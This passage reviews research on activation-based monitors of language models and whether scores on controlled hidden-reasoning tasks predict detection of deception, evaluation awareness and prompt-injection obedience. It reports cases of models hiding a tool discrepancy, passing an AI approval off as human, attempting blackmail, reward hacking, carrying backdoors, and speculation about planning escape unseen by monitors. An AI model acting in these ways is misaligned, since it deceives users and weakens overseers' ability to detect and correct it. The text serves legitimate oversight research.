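In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) directly compared monitors across models based on Llama 3.2 1B that write their reasoning, reason in latent steps or answer immediately. The monitors had to detect whether a model relied on a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably 1020. A case counted as positive if the model gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it.

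The hints were always correct, because with wrong hints a monitor could have spotted most cases of reliance just by checking whether the answer matched the hint. The researchers also fine-tuned each model to rely on hints, which let them compare models at similar rates of reliance.

Some monitors were trained on the model's visible output, and others were probes trained on its activations while it wrote the answer. The table shows their AUROC on two datasets not used to train them.

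| How the model reasons | Maths, from text | Maths, from activations | Everyday social questions, from text | Everyday social questions, from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Latent steps (CODI) | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Latent steps (SIM-CoT, a variant of CODI) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| No steps | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The probes did better than the text monitors in seven of the eight comparisons. On maths, however, a monitor that read the written steps did almost as well as a probe, because reliance on the hint often left a visible contradiction. On the maths problems used to develop the monitors, the answer contradicted the last written calculation in 79% of cases where the model had relied on the hint, and in 4% of the others. On commonsense questions, the sign was an answer that the reasoning never mentioned. It appeared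 in only 26% of cases where the model had relied on the hint, and in 7% of the others. A model can write plausible support for almost any answer to such a question.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and access to activations mattered more than whether the model wrote its reasoning. This gives some reason to expect that results from direct answers will carry over to chain of thought. But the experiment used one small base model with an artificially induced habit. Reliance on a hint is also a single fact about the whole response, so a probe could detect it at the answer without following any intermediate step.

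### How much can activations add to the text?

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove a limit on what a monitor can gain from reading a model's written reasoning. Let $Y$ be the property we want to detect, $X$ the prompt and $Z$ the written reasoning. If $\delta$ is the gain in accuracy when an ideal monitor reads the reasoning as well as the prompt, then

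$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y; Z \mid X)}$$

The term $I(Y; Z \mid X)$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the property beyond what the prompt already reveals. Applying the same argument to a monitor that reads the activations $H$ as well as the text gives

$$0 \le \delta_{\text{act}} \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y; H \mid X, Z)}$$

If the activations add 0.005 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. The bound is less useful when the activations add a lot of information. For example, if the text leaves a yes-or-no property as uncertain as a coin toss and the activations determine it, they add about 0.69 nats. The bound is then 118 percentage points, although the true gain is 50.

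The bound is also difficult to apply to concept monitors because, in an ordinary transformer, the tokens and weights completely determine the activations. For a fixed model, the activations on a text therefore contain no information, in this mathematical sense, beyond the text itself. An ideal text monitor could compute everything the model computed, including the spider, so it would gain nothing from the activations.

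Real text monitors can't do this. Anwar and colleagues attribute the monitors' errors to either wrongly predicting what the model will output after its reasoning or misjudging whether that output has the property in question. Activations can help by making the results of the model's computation easier to extract, but how much they help depends on the text monitor.

### The case for testing agents first

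The strongest objection to starting with single-pass tasks is that dangerous behaviour may require much longer reasoning. Sabotaging a project over several days would involve many decisions that depend on each other, and a model might have to write some of them down. A monitor's score on questions about spiders and capitals would then be weak evidence of how well it works in the cases that matter most.

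Balesni and colleagues, whose invented facts provide some of the cleanest single-pass tests, suggest that researchers who want confidence in monitoring written reasoning may need to move beyond multi-hop questions. They argue that what ultimately matters is "whether oversight mechanisms can catch misbehavior in practice", and they recommend end-to-end tests in which an agent attempts realistic tasks while another model monitors its reasoning. The same argument applies to concept monitors.

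One reply is that the amount models can do without writing out their reasoning is growing quickly. Ward and colleagues measured it on 43 benchmarks using 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and recommend that AI companies track it. Their median forecast was that by 2028 models would be able to do tasks that take people more than seven minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, gives an estimate of 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, which already exceeds that forecast.

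This estimate is rough because many of the benchmarks had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37. A direct calculation from the short-answer benchmarks gave 2.5 hours, but the figure fell to about 19 minutes when the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with much longer tasks and assumed Astra would fail them all. UK AISI's separate estimate, based only on maths, was 30 minutes.

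The improvement also varies greatly between tasks.

| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Strategic scheming, with numerical answers | 68% | 92% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra still failed most of the sudoku and KenKen puzzles, which usually take a person many dependent steps, so a half-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can carry out every half-hour plan in its activations. In the discussion of the estimate, one reader argued that a few minutes would be enough to consider escaping and choose harmless-looking ways to investigate how, and that a model could do this repeatedly during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes isn't enough for serious long-term planning or for evading good monitors, at least if AI companies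 are moderately competent.

Which part of a dangerous plan has to stay hidden matters a lot for concept monitors. A model may need to write down the details of a week of sabotage, but it could infer "this is a test" again in every forward pass without ever writing it down. Single-pass tasks are much more like this short inference than like the full plan.

Single-forward-pass tests also help explain failures in the larger tests. If an agent sabotages its work and a concept monitor reports nothing, the monitor may have missed the intention, or the model may not have represented it at the tokens the monitor read. An end-to-end test alone can't distinguish these explanations. If the same monitor also misses bridge entities that interventions have confirmed, the first explanation becomes more likely.

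## Whether scores on controlled tasks predict detection of deception and harmful intent

Suppose a concept monitor identifies the bridge entity (the unstated intermediate answer) in 95% of the two-hop questions in a careful test. A developer might conclude that the monitor would also notice if the model intended to deceive its users, reasoning that the model represents both the bridge entity and the intention without writing them down, so a method that can read one should be able to read the other.

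This holds only if an intention to deceive resembles the spider in the ways that matter to a monitor, and there are several reasons to doubt this. First, a model may have reason to hide an intention. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found that an oracle trained on a model that conceals a concept can become worse at reading that concept.

### Is it deceptive to answer 491?

While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a tool they had rigged to return 492. The system prompt told the model to report results accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that it answered 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned something else. The user got the right number but a false impression of where it came from. People would disagree about whether this was deception or a sensible correction.

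The NLA's descriptions referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer but not before, so the researchers think the model noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. In a similar case, the Jacobian lens showed "hiding" before the wrong result had come back. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* attributes this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. The monitors don't settle whether the model was being deceptive, and we can't score either reading until we have decided that.

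Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this problem is general. Evaluating a deception detector requires examples that can be confidently labeled as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack such examples. They consider several proposed workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own.

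Researchers can get clearly labeled examples of deception by telling a model to lie, but a monitor can then detect the instruction in the prompt without detecting any intention to deceive. If researchers instead wait for a model to say something false unprompted, they have to establish that it knew the truth. Bazzani and Mossing give the example of a model that agrees with a user's false claim, either to please the user or because it is confused.

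When researchers lack labels, they sometimes score one monitor against another. Gurnee and colleagues compared a Jacobian lens score for awareness of being tested with the NLA's flags on audit transcripts. The NLA had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions. The lens score separated these 198 from a sample of the others with an AUROC of 0.853. The two methods are quite different and agree well, but both could be responding to the same misleading feature of the text.

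### Harm without a representation of harm

A model has to identify the spider before it can count the legs, unless it takes a shortcut, but it can do something harmful without first representing the harm. For example, a model that learned to program from flawed code may write a security hole without representing it as a flaw, and a monitor that reports no harmful intent would then be right.

Even behaviour that began as deliberate could become automatic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could continue a Spanish passage without using the representation of "Spanish" that the lens displayed. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour that training has reinforced enough might similarly bypass the representations the lens reads. This is one reason they don't claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient.

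Conversely, a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. When an auditing agent gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", apparently because the model had recognised the trick. In another audit, Opus 4.6 had a second AI agent approve its action and then presented the approval as a human's. The lens again showed "fake" and "fraud". A monitor that only counts such words would raise the same alarm whether the model is deceiving someone or is the target of a deception. Finding the right word is enough in the spider task, but detecting deceptive intent also requires identifying who is deceiving whom.

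### One token or a whole passage

A bridge entity is often easiest to read at one or two known tokens, whereas a model might represent a deception throughout a long passage. Bazzani and Mossing found that this difference affects how a monitor should read the activations. To reduce the compute needed to monitor long transcripts, they averaged the activations over several neighbouring tokens before passing them to an NLA.

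On models with a secret word, performance fell steadily as the window widened, because the NLA's descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's reply than anywhere else. In another test, where the model had made up information, descriptions from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to mention the fabrication. Performance rose as the window widened, until the window extended beyond the passage. A developer who used secret words to choose the window would read single tokens and do worse at detecting fabrication.

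### Twelve alarms for every real case

Controlled tests usually contain many positive examples, but serious deception is probably rare in ordinary use. Suppose it occurs in one conversation in 1,000, and a monitor detects 90% of these cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other conversations. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 9,990. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is

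$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.083$$

If half of the test cases were positive, the same monitor would have a precision of 99%.

At 8% precision, people would have to read about twelve flagged conversations to find one real case. This may be acceptable if the monitor only selects transcripts for review, but it would be a serious problem if the monitor blocked responses automatically. To raise precision to 50% at the same detection rate, the developer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.09%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 3,300 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

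Those conversations also have to be realistic, because false alarms don't occur at random. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of awareness of being tested in two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. For a deception monitor, the equivalent might be conversations about fraud prevention, spy novels or poker. A test whose negative examples are questions about ants and bees gives little evidence of how the monitor would handle such conversations.

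### What monitors find in models trained to misbehave

Some of the best evidence that monitors can detect harmful tendencies comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to have them. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that was first trained on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, they made the reply begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were among the lens's top ten tokens. These words appeared often in the misaligned model and hardly ever in a baseline model.

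However, the signal was already substantial after the first stage, before reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat, so it may partly reflect the documents about cheating rather than an intention to cheat. The lens also showed the words when a prompt asked for a program to check credit card numbers and didn't mention any test that the model could game. The words therefore seem to reveal more about the model than about the particular reply. They could help a developer decide which models to investigate, but they wouldn't show which replies are deceptive.

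The lens gave a similar result on the model trained with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward system. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens on all kinds of prompt, including "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a baseline model. The logit lens showed neither word in the misaligned model. In the audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA helped agents uncover this kind of objective, but it did not help them find significantly more of the individual bad behaviours. As with secret words, fine-tuning may in both cases have left a constant trace that is easier to detect than a passing intention.

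An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which nobody had trained to misbehave, gives some evidence about passing thoughts. In the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions for 28 tokens that suggest an artificial situation. The share of responses in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180, though in most responses the model still refused on ethical grounds. The lens had therefore found that the suspicion of a test affected whether the model attempted blackmail, but the result doesn't show how reliably the lens would detect an intention to blackmail.

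### A lens tuned on hidden variables

If performance at reading hidden variables carries over to detecting harmful behaviour, improving a lens on the first task should also improve it on the second. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens, a modified Jacobian lens, offers a partial test. It groups activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian separately for each, and combines the averages using weights fitted so that the lens shows the hidden variable in questions such as "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?"

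*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* used this lens to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. The researchers subtracted the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, extracted the main directions of change, and decoded them into words. With the J++-lens, a word describing the backdoor was among the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, and it ranked higher than with the ordinary Jacobian lens in 11 of the 12.

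We would expect this if the skill carries over, but the J++-lens also calculates the derivatives in a way that reduces noise, so the hidden-variable questions may not explain the improvement. Results were mixed when the researchers decoded differences in activations, which are closer to what a concept monitor reads. The scoring also relied on a word for the backdoor that a real auditor would not know in advance.

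### When scores move in different directions

Bazzani and Mossing provide a more direct comparison. In November 2026, they reported how the scores of NLAs for Qwen3-8B changed over 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, averaged over four training recipes with three runs each. Some of their evaluations were controlled tasks, such as finding a secret word, and others were closer to the questions that arise in an audit.

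Auditors may want to know why a model gave a wrong answer. The researchers gave Qwen a series of 31 multiple-choice questions and marked one option in each with a black square. The square marked the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. They then removed the misleading square and asked again to see whether it had caused Qwen's error. A judge had to decide the same thing from the NLA's description of the activation at the last square. The test contained 438 cases in which the square had caused the error and 438 in which Qwen gave the same wrong answer without it.

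Other evaluations covered information that Qwen represents but can't readily report, such as a blog author's age group or the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of these questions, Qwen answered more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the original text.

All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, they diverged.

| What the NLA's description had to reveal | Score after the first 100 rounds |
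|---|---|
| A secret word | Kept rising for most of training |
| A concept injected into the activations | Kept rising for most of training |
| A plausible method for solving a maths problem without written reasoning | Fell |
| The period in which a book was written | Fell |
| Whether a misleading hint caused an error | Stayed flat |
| The age group of a blog's author | Stayed flat |

A developer who chose an NLA version by its secret-word score would probably pick a late one, which would be worse than an earlier one at revealing how the model solves maths problems. Both are controlled tasks unrelated to deception, so a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score even on another controlled task.

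The researchers then gave the NLA activations from several layers and from earlier tokens, and briefly rewarded it for making true claims. Most scores improved substantially, but those for misleading hints and authors' ages did not. The reward for true claims made the descriptions more accurate about the text but also made the NLA less sensitive to injected concepts.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest a different reason for each pattern. Some scores may have stayed flat because Qwen's activations contain little more of the relevant information. Whether a hint caused an error, for example, depends on what Qwen would have done without the hint, and Karvonen and colleagues also found that activation-based tools didn't help predict the effects of changing a prompt. Where scores fell, the information may be present but contribute little to reconstructing the activation, so training gradually replaces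 it with more useful details. The secret-word scores may have kept rising because training rewards including that information and the NLA was still learning to express it.

Scores on the test closest to deception varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use it to compare NLAs. In 62 clerical tasks, the information Qwen needed was unavailable. The researchers kept the cases where Qwen reliably made something up without saying so, then checked whether the NLA's descriptions revealed this, for example by mentioning "mock license records". The false-alarm rate on transcripts without fabrication was only about 1%.

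These results come from one small model and one type of monitor. The early gains on every test suggest that controlled tasks can identify monitors that barely work, but the tasks seem much less useful for choosing between monitors that work reasonably well.

### A model that marks its suspicions

Testing detectors of evaluation awareness requires knowing, for each prompt, whether the model thinks it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, from November 2026, obtains this information by training a model to add the symbol "§" to its answer when it believes it is being tested. The researchers taught Qwen3.5-27B this habit with about 164,000 fictional documents about a family of models that behaves this way. They then trained it not to mention the test or the symbol in its written reasoning.

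How often the symbol appeared depended strongly on what the model was told about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers with the standard system prompt, 94.3% when the prompt added that this was an evaluation, and none when the prompt said that it wasn't. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, it appeared in 99.7% of answers with the standard prompt. The model therefore mostly marked prompts that looked like exam questions. It responded much less to signs that a harmful request might be a trap, which matter more in safety testing.

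The researchers built the monitors with the original Qwen model so that the monitors couldn't learn what the symbol meant. They then used the monitors to try to predict from the fine-tuned model's activations whether the symbol would appear. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each monitor, measured at the marker that opens the assistant's reply.

| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
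|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (tests with varying cues) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (cues that suggest a test) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

None of the monitors did clearly better than chance on all four sets, and these scores are probably too high. The lens result comes from the best of 22 ways of scoring its output, and with Anthropic's word list the lens's median was barely above chance. The BBH scores are hard to interpret because a prompt's first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

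Some apparent errors may be correct readings. If the model recognises a test only after it starts reasoning about the question, a monitor should detect nothing at the beginning of the reply. The fine-tuned model may also represent its suspicion differently from the original model, which the researchers used to build the monitors. Still, the model relied on fairly obvious cues, so this task should have been easier than detecting a subtle suspicion in ordinary use.

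The weak oracle result fits the findings of *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (March 2026). The oracles showed some signal on tasks close to their training tasks but were of little use on the safety-relevant tasks the researchers tried. The researchers also found the oracles' performance very difficult to evaluate.

### Seeing an attack and obeying it

A monitor can also score well by detecting a dangerous situation without detecting what the model will do. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) tested this with prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads. In one case, a user asked when their next yoga class was, and a calendar entry contained an instruction to send an email first.

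The main test used Qwen2.5-7B in 280 cases, 240 with an attack and 40 without. The model obeyed the attacker in 141 of the 240 and took no unsafe action in the other 99. A probe trained to separate the 141 unsafe cases from all the rest gave a warning before the unsafe action in all 141. But it also gave a warning in all 99 cases where the attack failed and in 18 of the 40 without an attack.

Sinha scored the probe on two questions to see what it had learned. The probe distinguished attacked from clean cases perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but its AUROC was only 0.672 when it had to predict which attacked cases would lead to an unsafe action. Sinha cites a more extreme example from Fomin and colleagues, whose detector had a perfect AUROC on specially constructed examples but fired in none of 342 cases where a model then acted unsafely.

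Sinha then trained probes only on attacked cases, so that they couldn't succeed by detecting the attack. The same type of probe now scored 0.763 and a stronger type scored 0.853, so the activations did contain information about what the model would do. The text did too, since a simple classifier that read only the visible words scored 0.855. The model itself scored only 0.615 when it had to predict from the text whether it would obey.

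The details varied between models. In Mistral 7B, the probe trained to separate unsafe cases from all others predicted unsafe actions fairly well (0.835), but it tended to score attacked cases lower than clean ones (0.282). The experiments used short, three-step sequences and attackers who didn't adapt to the monitor, so performance in real use could be worse.

Standard two-hop questions don't test whether a monitor can detect what a model has decided. The prompt about web-spinning animals determines both the intermediate concept, "spider", and the correct answer, so a monitor can score perfectly by finding what the prompt implies. An intention depends on the model's decision, which can differ even between similar prompts. A controlled task closer to detecting intent would give a model the same information in every case, let it choose between two actions, and measure whether the monitor can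 predict the choice.

### How to test the prediction directly

The most direct way to find out whether controlled tasks predict performance on deception is to score many monitors on both and compare the rankings. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If there are $n$ monitors and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of monitor $i$, then, as long as there are no ties,

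$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five monitors rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at finding bridge entities and 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 at detecting deception. The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 0.8$. Two unrelated rankings of five monitors would agree at least this well about one time in 15. A convincing study would need perhaps 20 or more monitors that differ in more than a few training settings.

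All the monitors should read the same model, and the researchers should fix layers, token positions and word lists before looking at the deception results. On each task, they should subtract a text-only baseline's score from each monitor's score. Otherwise, verbalizers built on more capable language models might score higher on both tasks just because they guess better from the text.

The study would still need trustworthy labels for deception, so it would face the problem that Smith and colleagues describe. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by using several imperfect tests, such as silent fabrication, a marker for suspected tests, and prompt injections that a model sometimes obeys. If bridge-entity scores predicted the rankings on all of these tests, a flaw in one set of labels would be less likely to explain the result. If they predicted the rankings on only some, developers would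 learn which kinds of hidden reasoning a controlled task can stand in for.

Even a high rank correlation wouldn't show that the best monitor is good enough to use. Twenty monitors could rank in the same order on both tasks while the best detected only 30% of deceptive replies. The study should also report each monitor's detection rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate, measured on realistic harmless conversations.
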